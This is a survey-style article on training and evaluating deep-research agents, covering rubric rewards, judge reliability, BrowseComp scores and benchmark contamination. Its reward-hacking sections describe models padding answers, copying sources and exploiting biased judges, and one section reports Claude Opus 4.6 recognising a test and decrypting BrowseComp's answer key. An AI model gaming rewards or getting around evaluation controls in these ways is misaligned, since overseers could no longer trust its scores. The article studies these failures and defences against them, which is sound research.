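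*QUEST* also tried DPO, but on pairs of whole reports, and found the training unstable and prone to overfitting. The paper suggests this may be because small differences in score often did not reflect real differences in quality. MindDR's pairs for tables and dates targeted specific faults, which probably gave the model a clearer training signal.

### One agent or several

Step-DeepResearch uses a single agent that plans, searches, checks and writes in one loop. The agent can revise its plan whenever a source undermines it. The reward for the report also applies to every earlier decision, including which searches to make. MindDR instead trains its search agents on short-answer questions, and success on those does not guarantee they will find what a report needs. MindDR argues that a single reward for the whole process would be too sparse and noisy to show which steps helped. Step-DeepResearch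 relies on PPO's critic to deal with this problem.

A single agent can still benefit from an explicit plan. *DeepPlanner* (2025) describes an agent retrained without an initial planning step. In one short-answer task, it merged parts of two names, drifted to an unrelated person and gave the wrong answer. This single example is little evidence of how often such errors happen.

Dividing the work among agents keeps each agent's research context small and lets an editor rewrite one section without regenerating the rest. A single agent can gain some of these advantages through its tools. Step-DeepResearch stores long tool results in files and edits a report by replacing fragments, which cuts the output tokens for local changes by more than 70%. LongCat's local editors, however, must read the entire draft. *WebWeaver* (2025) combines features of both designs. Its planner revises the outline as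 it searches, and its writer then works on one section at a time, retrieving only the evidence that the outline cites for that section.

The most direct comparison favours dividing the work. With the same older LongCat model, the full workflow averaged 58.1 on three report benchmarks, compared with 47.0 for a single agent that searched and then wrote the report. But the LongCat team did not give both setups the same amount of computation, and the single agent had not gone through StepFun's training for the whole task. The StepFun team itself plans to try separate planners, retrievers, verifiers and writers, hoping that agents that check one another will invent fewer claims.

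## Rewarding reports with rubrics

A report has no reference answer to compare it with, so developers give a judge model a rubric for each question and combine the judge's verdicts into one number.

### The rubric score

Suppose a question $x$ has $K$ criteria. Criterion $r_k$ has weight $w_k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The judge reads the report $y$ and gives each criterion a score $J$ of 1 if the description fits the report, 0.5 if it partly fits and 0 if it doesn't. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, calculate the total as

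$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, J(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}.$$

For the family trip to Japan in the previous section, a rubric might give a weight of 3 to noticing the extra day, 2 to keeping transfers short and 1 to citing opening hours, with −2 for recommending sushi restaurants. A report that notices the extra day, shortens only some transfers, cites no opening hours and recommends a sushi restaurant has judge scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and 1:

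$$S = \frac{3(1) + 2(0.5) + 1(0) - 2(1)}{3+2+1} = \frac{2}{6} \approx 0.33.$$

Without the sushi restaurant it would score 4/6, or about 0.67. A report with enough faults can score below zero.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula, which gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The same report then scores 4/8, or 0.5. The choice of formula makes no difference to standard GRPO, which cancels any constant or scale that all the attempts share. Only the criteria on which the attempts differ affect training.

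### Why fixed rubrics fall short

The simplest rubric grades every report on whether it is comprehensive, thorough, accurate and coherent, whatever the question. A better option is to have a language model write criteria for each question from memory. Shao and colleagues call these *closed-book* rubrics, and found that only 22% of the criteria in them stated a specific fact that the report should contain, compared with 56% of criteria written after a web search. A vague criterion such as "The response should discuss benchmarks" is easy to satisfy, even with benchmarks that don't exist. A model writing from memory also cannot require a recent finding that isn't in its training data.

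The faults that will appear during training are also hard to predict. In a small experiment, Shao and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on one request, for a survey of methods that let language models answer from retrieved documents. The rubric started with one criterion, that the survey should mention the first paper on the subject. Some attempts contained Python code instead of a survey, which the fixed rubric did not penalise. In a second run, a model added new criteria during training, including one against irrelevant code, and attempts containing such code became less common.

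### DR Tulu's evolving rubrics

DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter agent from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 demonstrations, most of them generated by GPT-5. Around 10,000 of these end in long answers and the rest in short ones. For RL, they used about 9,000 questions that call for long answers. About 5,000 of these questions came from real users of search assistants and a scientific question-answering tool, and the rest came from an existing data set with its own rubrics.

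For each user question, a program first searches the web or a database of scientific papers. A language model then writes criteria from the top ten results, and these stay in the rubric throughout training. Each training step adds to them:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at the question.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the attempts, including their search results, and writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones describe strengths or newly found facts that the rubric does not yet cover, and negative ones describe faults.
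3. GPT-4.1-mini scores each attempt on the whole rubric, and GRPO updates the agent.
4. The program deletes any added criterion on which all eight attempts scored the same. It keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those with the highest standard deviation.

The rubric writer has an advantage over the agent because it sees eight attempts at once. If only one attempt found an important clinical trial, the writer can make that trial a criterion, and the other seven lose marks for missing it.

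When there are more than five criteria, the selection rule favours those that split the eight attempts evenly over those that reward a rare discovery. A criterion's standard deviation is 0.5 if four attempts meet it, but only 0.33 if one does. The rule also deletes the penalty for a fault once no attempt shows it, so GPT-4.1 has to identify the fault again if it returns.

### Rewards for format, searches and citations

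DR Tulu also has three smaller rewards. The format reward gives 0.5 for marking the final answer correctly, 0.3 for including at least one citation and 0.2 for making at least one search. It reached its maximum early in training. The search reward is the number of searches divided by three, capped at 1.

For the citation reward, a model splits the report into claims. For a claim $c$ with a citation, a judge scores the support $s(c)$ as 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how fully the cited text backs the claim, and the relevance $p(c)$ as 1 or 0. For a claim without a citation, $p(c)$ is 1, and $s(c)$ is 0 if the claim needs a citation and 1 if it does not. The reward is

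$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6 \cdot \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{2\,s(c)\,p(c)}{s(c)+p(c)} \;+\; 0.4\,v,$$

where $C$ is the set of claims and $v$ is the share of citations that point to text the agent actually retrieved. (If $s$ and $p$ are both 0, the fraction counts as 0.)

Suppose a report makes four claims. The cited text fully supports the first claim and partly supports the second. The third cites an irrelevant page, and the fourth needs a citation but has none. The claims score 1, 0.67, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.42. If all the citations point to retrieved text, the reward is $0.6 \times 0.42 + 0.4 = 0.65$, even though half the claims have no support. A false claim also gets full marks if the cited page contains the same error.

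This reward requires many calls to the judge, which slowed training considerably. Shao and colleagues turned it off after step 650, when it had stopped improving. In a comparison that continued to step 1,300, the agent averaged 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. But citation quality later declined in the main run, and they turned the reward back on from step 3,350 to the end. The comparison was probably too short to show the decline.

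### What DR Tulu gained

The final run took 4,000 steps and about 27,000 GPU hours, or 70 days on 16 H100 GPUs. More GPUs would not have made it faster, because the search services' limits on requests determined its speed.

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (scientific literature) | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA (academic questions) | 68.5 | 75.7 |
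| DeepResearch Bench (general research) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| Average as reported | 53.9 | 65.6 |

(The four scores after fine-tuning actually average 54.5, so RL added about 11 points.) Better citations explain part of the gain. The ScholarQA-CS2 score is the mean of four measures. Two of them, citation precision (up from 65.3 to 90.5) and citation recall (up from 51.6 to 71.6), account for about 11 of the 16 points gained on that benchmark.

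Shao and colleagues also compared fixed rubrics over 500 training steps, starting from an earlier fine-tuned model that averaged 54.7. A single general list barely changed the average, at 54.8, raising the ScholarQA-CS2 score but lowering the other three. Closed-book rubrics raised the average to 55.6 and search-based ones to 56.7.

In a longer comparison, adding new criteria during training gained up to two points over using search-based rubrics alone. The gap was still growing, so it might have been larger after 4,000 steps. Even so, most of DR Tulu's improvement probably came from RL with the initial rubrics rather than from changing them.

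The method does not depend on a strong judge. With Qwen3-8B as both judge and rubric writer, the agent averaged 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 when GPT models filled those roles. The agent also started from Qwen3-8B, so it was not simply learning a stronger model's preferences during RL, although its demonstrations came from GPT-5.

### Other ways to write a rubric

A rubric written after the question may require things the user didn't ask for or leave out things they did. *DEEPRUBRIC* avoids this by creating the question and the rubric together. A language model splits a topic into smaller and smaller sub-questions and finds documents for each, producing a tree of about 55 nodes. It then converts about five of the most detailed sub-questions into criteria and writes a question that asks for the same information. A second model checks each question-rubric pair and revises most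 of them. The finished rubrics average seven criteria, of which 58% concern facts and 42% reasoning or synthesis.

To test the rubrics, the developers took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors. The tree-based rubrics scored the original report higher than the altered one 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for rubrics written from the question after a search.

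An 8-billion-parameter agent trained on about 9,000 of these questions averaged 68.3 on the table's three benchmarks other than HealthBench, after 750 GPU hours of RL. *DEEPRUBRIC* compares this with an earlier version of DR Tulu that scored 68.2 after 9,700 GPU hours. DR Tulu's final version averages 69.8 on the same benchmarks, so the new agent comes close with far less GPU time. Some of the saving probably comes from using stored pages instead of the live web. The new agent needed about a seventh as many attempts as the earlier DR Tulu.

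*DEEPRUBRIC*'s comparison contradicts one of DR Tulu's findings. With the same training questions, closed-book rubrics led to an average score of 64.8 and search-based rubrics to 63.3. This may be because *DEEPRUBRIC*'s questions cover several sub-topics, and a search for the whole question may find pages about only one of them, which would make the criteria too narrow. The difference is small in both papers, so it remains unclear whether searching once before writing a rubric is better than not searching.

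Another approach is to learn rubrics from human preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* uses GRPO to train a model that writes rubrics. Experts first compared 5,651 pairs of reports, each pair answering the same question, with three votes per pair. The model receives +1 if its rubric gives the higher score to the report the experts preferred, and −1 otherwise. The reward also includes a judge model's rating of the rubric and a penalty for invalid formatting.

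The developers used the resulting rubrics to train Tongyi DeepResearch to write reports within a multi-agent workflow. It scored 49.3 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 43.4 when GPT-5 wrote the rubrics. They trained the agent on 32 GPUs and used another 192 to run the judge model to score the reports.

*QUEST* organises each rubric as a tree. For fact-finding tasks, the lowest level consists of yes-or-no checks, and a program combines the results into a score with partial credit. For reports, the top level is always instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight, with more specific criteria below. The judge reads the agent's report alongside a reference report by another model and scores both, which should help it notice small differences. The raw score is $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the weighted total for the agent's report and $b$ is the total for the reference. Totals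 of 0.6 and 0.8 would give 0.43, and a score above 0.5 means the judge rated the agent's report higher. Higher raw scores earn larger rewards, and a separate reward covers fact-checking. *QUEST* takes its four top-level criteria from DeepResearch Bench, which it also uses as a test, so part of the agent's score there may reflect familiarity with the grading.

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* also credits a checklist-style judge. StepFun's agent scored 61.42 on ResearchRubrics, which has 20 to 43 criteria per task. However, the agent's earlier version showed that a good checklist score does not guarantee good analysis.

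### How well judges agree with experts

Judge models are fairly reliable on individual criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human graders on medical and scientific answers. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. Human graders agree with one another roughly as well.

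Developers often use cheaper judges for training, since every attempt needs scoring. On scientific answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of the three stronger models on 92% of criteria, but GPT-4o-mini agreed on only 76%. GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted a criterion in 19.8% of its verdicts and wrongly rejected one in 4.4%. A model can exploit wrong acceptances during RL.

Choosing between two whole reports is much harder. The table shows how often each method chose the same report as the majority of three experts in the study of human preferences.

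| Method | Agreement with experts' choice (%) |
|---|---|
| One general rubric | 48.8 |
| GPT-5 comparing the two reports directly | 59.9 |
| Rubrics written by GPT-5 | 60.8 |
| Rubrics from a trained Qwen3-30B model | 65.7 |

Guessing would give 50%. The test was hard because the developers kept only the two best reports for each question. Two experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper limit. But a majority of three votes is usually more reliable than one expert's opinion, so a good rubric could in principle exceed that figure. Experts agreed most on law and science and least on arts and everyday life.

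A judge's scores can also be consistent but wrong. When Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the same answers twice, the averages on HealthBench and ResearchQA changed by less than 0.3 points. The averages therefore contain little random noise, but GPT-4.1 could still have favored a certain style both times.

### Gaming the rubric

Models can learn to raise their scores without writing better reports, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a model can copy its sources word for word. Every claim then matches its citation, so the citation reward is high even if the report is little more than a collection of excerpts. Shao and colleagues give this as an example of a fault that new negative criteria can catch, but they don't report how common it was.

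The most detailed measurements come from 2026 experiments on medical answers, scientific answers and instruction following, not on agents that search the web. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical answers and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise during training.

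The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as if the answer had stated it, or accepted a related but different point. DR Tulu's instructions for writing the initial rubrics call for several requirements in each criterion, which makes the first mistake more likely, though half marks for partial answers should reduce the effect. *DEEPRUBRIC*'s checker looks for criteria that combine too many requirements.

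A better judge does not prevent padding if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. The three strong judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

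The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% required the judge to check that a statement was true or that the answer had avoided a fault. The easiest way to score well was therefore to add more material, and the number of incorrect claims rose as answers grew longer. The paper checked its judges against human graders only on individual criteria, so experts might not share the judges' overall preference for the original model.

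In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a judge they had deliberately biased to give a 0.5 bonus for a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing, a fixed format or praise for the model's own answer. The model exploited the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones.

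Training with a judge that rewarded self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training with an unaltered judge raised it to 47.4. Real judges' biases are probably weaker than a bonus of 0.5 and harder to separate from one another.

DR Tulu shows some signs of the same problem. Without initial fine-tuning, the agent earned a higher reward during RL but did much worse on the benchmarks. However, the fully trained agent also improved according to judges other than GPT-4.1-mini, the training judge, so it did more than learn to exploit that judge. There is also little sign of padding, as answer precision on ScholarQA-CS2, which concerns relevance, rose from 91.0 to 98.8, and readability on DeepResearch Bench improved slightly.

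### Making rubrics harder to game

Developers can stop training before the model gets worse, but they can't tell when to stop from the training score. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science questions peaked at 67.5% on ResearchQA, as scored by an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then fell to about 46% by step 600. On the medical questions, the training judge's score kept rising long after the independent score had peaked. The independent judge cost 20 times as much to run as the training judge, so it was affordable only for occasional checks.

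Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that requires no outside judge. They show the model the rubric and have it write ten answers to each question, then measure how much less probable the model finds those answers when it cannot see the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\,\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\,\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. As the model learns to meet the rubric unprompted, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. In all four main runs it peaked within 100 steps of the strong judges' rubric score. It cannot reveal a flaw in the rubric itself, though, so it would not have detected the padding.

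Yang and colleagues instead remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion is not rewarded every time. All attempts at a question lose the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. But if three criteria require nearly the same thing, dropping each with 50% probability still leaves at least one 87.5% of the time. A variant therefore groups similar criteria and drops them together.

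Between steps 400 and 600, the science model averaged 57.4% with half the criteria removed, compared with 50.4% with the full rubric. But it had still fallen 16 points from its peak by step 600. Stopping either run near step 200 would have given a better model than continuing with this method.

*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before RL starts. Developers could combine this with random removal. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to faults, adding criteria for specific errors and updating rubrics during training. DR Tulu already does the last two, but its ablation tests them together with new positive criteria, so it is hard to tell how much the penalties for errors contributed.

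## How far performance has risen and what the scores measure

When OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025, its deep research agent scored 51.5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%. The table lists some scores from between those dates, mostly from Steel.dev's leaderboard of developer-reported results.

| Date | System | Weights | BrowseComp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI deep research | closed | 51.5 |
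| Autumn 2025 | Tongyi DeepResearch (30B) | open | 43.4 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | closed | 77.9 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 85.9 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | closed | 90.1 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) | open | 91.2 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | closed | 90.8 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | closed | 91.5 |
| September 2026 | AREX-2 (27B) | open | 84.0 |

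Teams of agents score a little higher than single agents. Claude Mythos 5 reached 93.3% with several agents and 88.0% with one, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.2% with four agents and 90.4% with one.

The best single-agent score has risen by less than two points since April 2026, probably because few solvable questions remain. A score of 91.5% leaves about 108 wrong answers, and some of those questions may have a second valid answer. Small gaps between the leaders mean little. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 0.7 points, or nine questions, and OpenAI reports the highest score across effort settings. OpenAI's table also gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 87.4%, while Steel.dev lists 88.0% from another company's measurement.

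Small open models have improved even faster. *AREX-2* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter agent from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that scored almost twice as high as the similarly sized Tongyi DeepResearch. A 4-billion-parameter version of its predecessor, AREX, scored 70.7%, well above OpenAI's original deep research agent.

### What caused the rise

A higher score can come from a better starting model, better training, more searching per question or a better search engine. Developers seldom change these one at a time.

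The effect of extra searching is the easiest to measure because searching more requires no new training. AREX-2 scored 64.8% when it averaged 47 calls to the model per question and 84.0% when it averaged 143. After each round of research, it accepts the answer, refines it or starts again based on its own confidence, without any hint about whether the answer is right. In a test of memory strategies on 200 BrowseComp questions, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also found that strategies that led to more steps scored higher.

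A higher token limit helps only if the model can use the extra tokens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a meaningful improvement, mostly on very hard questions, when the limit rose from one million to ten million tokens per question. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not benefit from a higher limit. Opus 4.6 also scored about 20 points higher than Opus 4.5 at the same average number of tokens, so the model had improved too.

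The harness also affects scores. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) ran 11 models with the same tools, a 256,000-token context window and a 250-step limit, without summarising or deleting old material. The table compares some of these results with scores from the developers' own setups. The last column gives scores on a newer set of questions about recent events.

| Model | BrowseComp, developer's setup (%) | BrowseComp, common setup (%) | Recent events, common setup (%) |
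|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9 | 67.0 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.4 | 61.4 | 38.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.2 | 62.4 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7 | 72.1 | 43.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 79.3 | 68.0 | 33.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 | 41.4 |

On BrowseComp, the models score 5 to 22 points lower in the common setup, and their ranking changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro falls from first to fourth, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rises from last to second. Some of the loss may come from settings other than the harness, such as how long each model reasons. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces a family of Arabic-centric models, states that its own BrowseComp comparisons are not strictly fair because the harness differs between models. The choice of search engine also affects scores, by 14 points for GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus.

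Starting models have also become much better at search. Qwen3.5-35B, a general-purpose model, scores 61.0%, almost 18 points more than Tongyi DeepResearch, which Alibaba built specifically for research from an earlier Qwen model of similar size. This improvement may itself come from more search training, because developers now train general models to search too.

Specialised training still seems to improve performance. *AREX* reports that its 122-billion-parameter agent, which scored 82.5%, outperformed the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, a model from the same family as the agent's base model. In the open projects that measured individual training stages, mid-training added about 6 points to the BrowseComp score and RL added between 1.5 and 11.

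AREX-2 shows how hard it is to go further than this. Its developers kept the research data from AREX and added demonstrations from machine-learning engineering and competitive programming. In each demonstration, a teacher agent works on one task for hours and sees a score after every submission. If the final result is good, the developers keep the whole record, including the failed attempts, but train the student only on the steps that made progress. They suggest that this teaches a general skill of improving an answer over many rounds.

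The results fit that idea. At about 140 turns per question, AREX-2 scored more than 12 points higher than the 122-billion-parameter AREX, even though none of the new demonstrations involved a research task. AREX nearly catches up with more turns, and its published score is only 1.5 points lower. AREX-2's advantage is therefore mainly that it needs fewer turns.

The newer base model could explain much of AREX-2's gain over AREX, since AREX-2 started from Qwen3.8 and AREX from Qwen3.5. The AREX-2 paper separates the effects of training, extra rounds and reference documents only on MLE-bench Lite, a machine-learning test. Reference documents and more rounds raised the untrained model's score on that test from 28.8 to 68.2, and training then raised it to 81.8. If BrowseComp follows a similar pattern, training accounts for a minority of the improvement there, but nobody has run the same comparison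 on it.

Outsiders cannot tell how much each training stage contributed to the gains of closed models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish scores for the starting model or for versions with one stage removed. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) examined model releases and evaluation papers and found that only about 13% reported how much computation and other help the model had received. The figure is approximate because the study's coders often disagreed about how to classify a document.

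### Remembering an answer instead of finding it

A model can also score well on BrowseComp by answering many of the questions from memory, even though people wrote them to require a long search. LiveBrowseComp tested six models without any tools, with four attempts at each question. The models answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once, depending on the model. Accuracy on a single attempt must be lower.

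The researchers then tested the models on BrowseComp-Plus after removing every page that supported a correct answer, so the models could still search but could not find confirmation. They scored 6.2% on average, compared with 26.1% without tools. The researchers conclude that agents often guess from memory and search mainly to check the guess. In support of this, more than half of the agents' queries contained key information that had first appeared in their own reasoning. The drop in score is harder to interpret, because an agent that finds no evidence and abandons its guess loses a point, even though most users would probably want it to do that.

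To reduce the role of memory, the team had people write 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. One asks the model to name a software product with a recently disclosed vulnerability. Without tools, no model answered more than 2% of these questions. With tools, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The new set does not seem harder to research, since a separate group of people solved 31% of the new questions they tried and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. But the new questions cover different subjects, drawing on databases of films, games, sports results, earthquakes and software flaws, which may suit agents less well.

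Comparing successive versions of a model gives some idea of how much recent progress depends on memory. In the common setup, DeepSeek gained 10.0 points on BrowseComp between V3.2 and V4 Pro, but only 0.7 on the new questions. GLM gained 9.0 and 5.4 points between versions 5.0 and 5.1, and Kimi gained 1.8 and 1.2 between K2.5 and K2.6. All three improved less on the new questions, as they would if part of their BrowseComp gain came from knowing more. But with only 335 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

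The new test will also become less useful as later models train on its facts and can again answer from memory, unless the researchers keep replacing the questions.

### Good searchers can write bad reports

BrowseComp scores are weak evidence of whether an agent can write a useful report. Shao and colleagues used the same four report benchmarks to test DR Tulu and several agents trained mainly on short answers, with instructions to write a full report.

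| System | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher-Web-7B | 26.9 | −13.0 | 19.4 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Search-R1-7B | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with search tools, no further training | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with simple retrieval | 40.4 | 16.5 | 56.1 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 42.5 | 33.7 | 64.8 | 36.7 | 44.4 |
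| Tongyi DeepResearch (30B) | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI deep research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| DR Tulu-8B, after RL | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |

(HealthBench subtracts points for harmful content, so scores can be negative.)

Search-R1, which learned from short factual questions, averaged 14.9. A Qwen3-8B model with no research training averaged 36.5 when it received retrieved text and wrote an answer. This does not prove that short-answer training damaged Search-R1's writing, because Search-R1 started from an older Qwen model. Search-R1 also gives no citations, which lowers its ScholarQA-CS2 score, but this explains little of the gap because the averages without that benchmark are 12.4 and 35.3.

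Some of these agents can write better reports than their scores suggest. WebThinker-32B-DPO averaged 28.9 as a free-running agent and 50.2 within a fixed report-writing process. The free-running version may have given the brief answers that its training rewarded. More freedom did not help the untrained Qwen3-8B either, which did worse with DR Tulu's search tools than with simple retrieval on every benchmark except ScholarQA-CS2.

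Tongyi DeepResearch is a partial exception. Its RL also rewarded only correct short answers, yet it averaged 50.0, the best result among the short-answer agents. Its larger model and extensive mid-training probably helped. It still scored almost 16 points below DR Tulu, which has about a quarter as many parameters but was trained to write reports. Part of DR Tulu's lead may come from familiarity with the test format, since both its training and these benchmarks use rubrics.

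### What a report score means

The main report benchmarks use different scales. On DeepResearch Bench, as in QUEST's reward, a judge model rates both the agent's report and a reference report, and the score is the agent's rating as a percentage of the two ratings' sum. A report rated equal to the reference therefore scores 50, and strong systems score close to that. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 with search scored 50.7, Gemini Deep Research 48.8 and OpenAI's agent 46.9. MindDR's developers later reported 51.8. This scale makes differences look small, since DR Tulu's 45.4 corresponds to about 83% of the reference's rating and GPT-5's 50.7 to about 103%.

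DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics check a report against a list of criteria. LongCat's full workflow scored about 49 on a sample from DeepResearch Bench II and 79 on a sample from ResearchRubrics, so a score means little without the name of the benchmark. *Step 3.5 Flash* lists a ResearchRubrics score of 51.85 for the commercial agent MiniMax Agent Pro, about ten points below StepFun's own research agent. The ResearchRubrics figures come from different developers and sets of tasks, so they give only a rough ranking.

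### Answers that leak through search

An agent that can search the web may find a test's answers there while taking the test, even if the test came out after the model finished training. NIST, the US standards agency, lists internet access as a common cause of this problem.

Scale AI's *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) found that agents retrieved benchmark data from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data sets, on about 3% of questions. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%, which would lower the overall score by only about half a point. But other sites may also have leaked benchmark data.

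Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three kinds of leak: search results that point to a benchmark's files or an exam site, pages that contain the question without its answer, and pages that contain both. They looked for suspicious web addresses and text that overlapped with the question, then had a judge model decide whether a page gave away the answer. On one test, the judge found 83% of the answer leaks that people had identified, with no false alarms.

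When Tongyi DeepResearch answered six sets of medical questions, only finding pages with the answer consistently helped. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, the agent's current answer was correct 8% of the time just before it found such a page and 90% just after. Finding a benchmark's files or the question without its answer often made no difference or coincided with lower accuracy.

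The agent found leaked answers online for 24% of the questions from MedMCQA, an older set of Indian entrance-exam questions, but for under 3% of those from MedQA. It scored 87.3% on MedMCQA with search and 72.5% without. On the questions without a leaked answer it scored about 85% with search, so if the leaked questions were equally hard, leaks accounted for only about two of the 14.8 points that search added.

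Wang and colleagues report that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on a set of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That seems too high, because the agent found explicit answers to only three of those questions, which could add at most two points. The figure appears to compare all 149 questions with the 77 for which no suspicious web address turned up, and those 77 may have been harder.

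Leaks also depend on where an agent searches. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, although it could gain little from them because it already scored 97% without search. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on these questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

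### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answer key

BrowseComp has had leaks too. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores after an improved detection program flagged questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. It made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model and setup | Questions flagged | Share of 1,266 questions (%) | Old score (%) | Corrected score (%) |
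|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | 0.24 | 83.97 | 83.73 |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 0.87 | 86.81 | 86.57 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | 0.71 | 74.72 | 74.01 |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 0.87 | 82.62 | 82.07 |

OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, describes the most unusual route to a benchmark's answers. The model reportedly recognised that it was taking a test, worked out that the test was BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key. The entry classes this as a hazard because it caused no actual harm, but notes that systems might get around controls in the same way outside a test.

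For Opus 4.6, the flagged share was more than three times as high with several agents as with one. More agents open more pages, so they have more chances to come across an answer. But the difference was much smaller for Sonnet 4.6, and the single-agent counts include only cases that an earlier check had missed, so it is unclear how much using several agents increases the risk.

The corrections are small partly because the models could solve many of these questions anyway. For the multi-agent setups, Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the flagged questions. Opus 4.6 still got 8 of its 11 right, and Sonnet 4.6 got 5 of 11. Anthropic marked the flagged single-agent questions wrong without rerunning them, which probably lowered those scores slightly too much. The largest correction is 0.7 points, so the leaks Anthropic found explain very little of BrowseComp's 40-point rise, though undetected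 leaks could explain more of it.

### Keeping answers away from agents

The simplest defence is a *blocklist* of sites that the agent may not search or open. Anthropic uses one for both searching and opening pages on Humanity's Last Exam. A blocklist covers only the addresses that developers know about, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reads every transcript for signs that the model found an answer online. People check the cases it flags, and confirmed ones count as wrong. An improved version of this check later found three more cases and lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

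A *canary string* is a unique piece of text that a test's creators put in every file. Developers can remove documents containing it from their training data, and a harness can discard web pages that contain it. Neither filter catches a question that someone has copied to a forum without the string. Encrypting the answers or requiring registration to download a test makes accidental leaks less likely, but Opus 4.6 showed that encryption alone may not stop a capable agent.

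A fixed collection of pages, such as the one Chen and colleagues built for BrowseComp-Plus, prevents leaks from the live web. It also lets every model search the same material, which is why *Jais 3* uses it for its smaller models. A model may still remember the answers, however. Questions about recent events largely solve that problem for a while, but an agent searching the live web can still find leaked answers once someone posts them.

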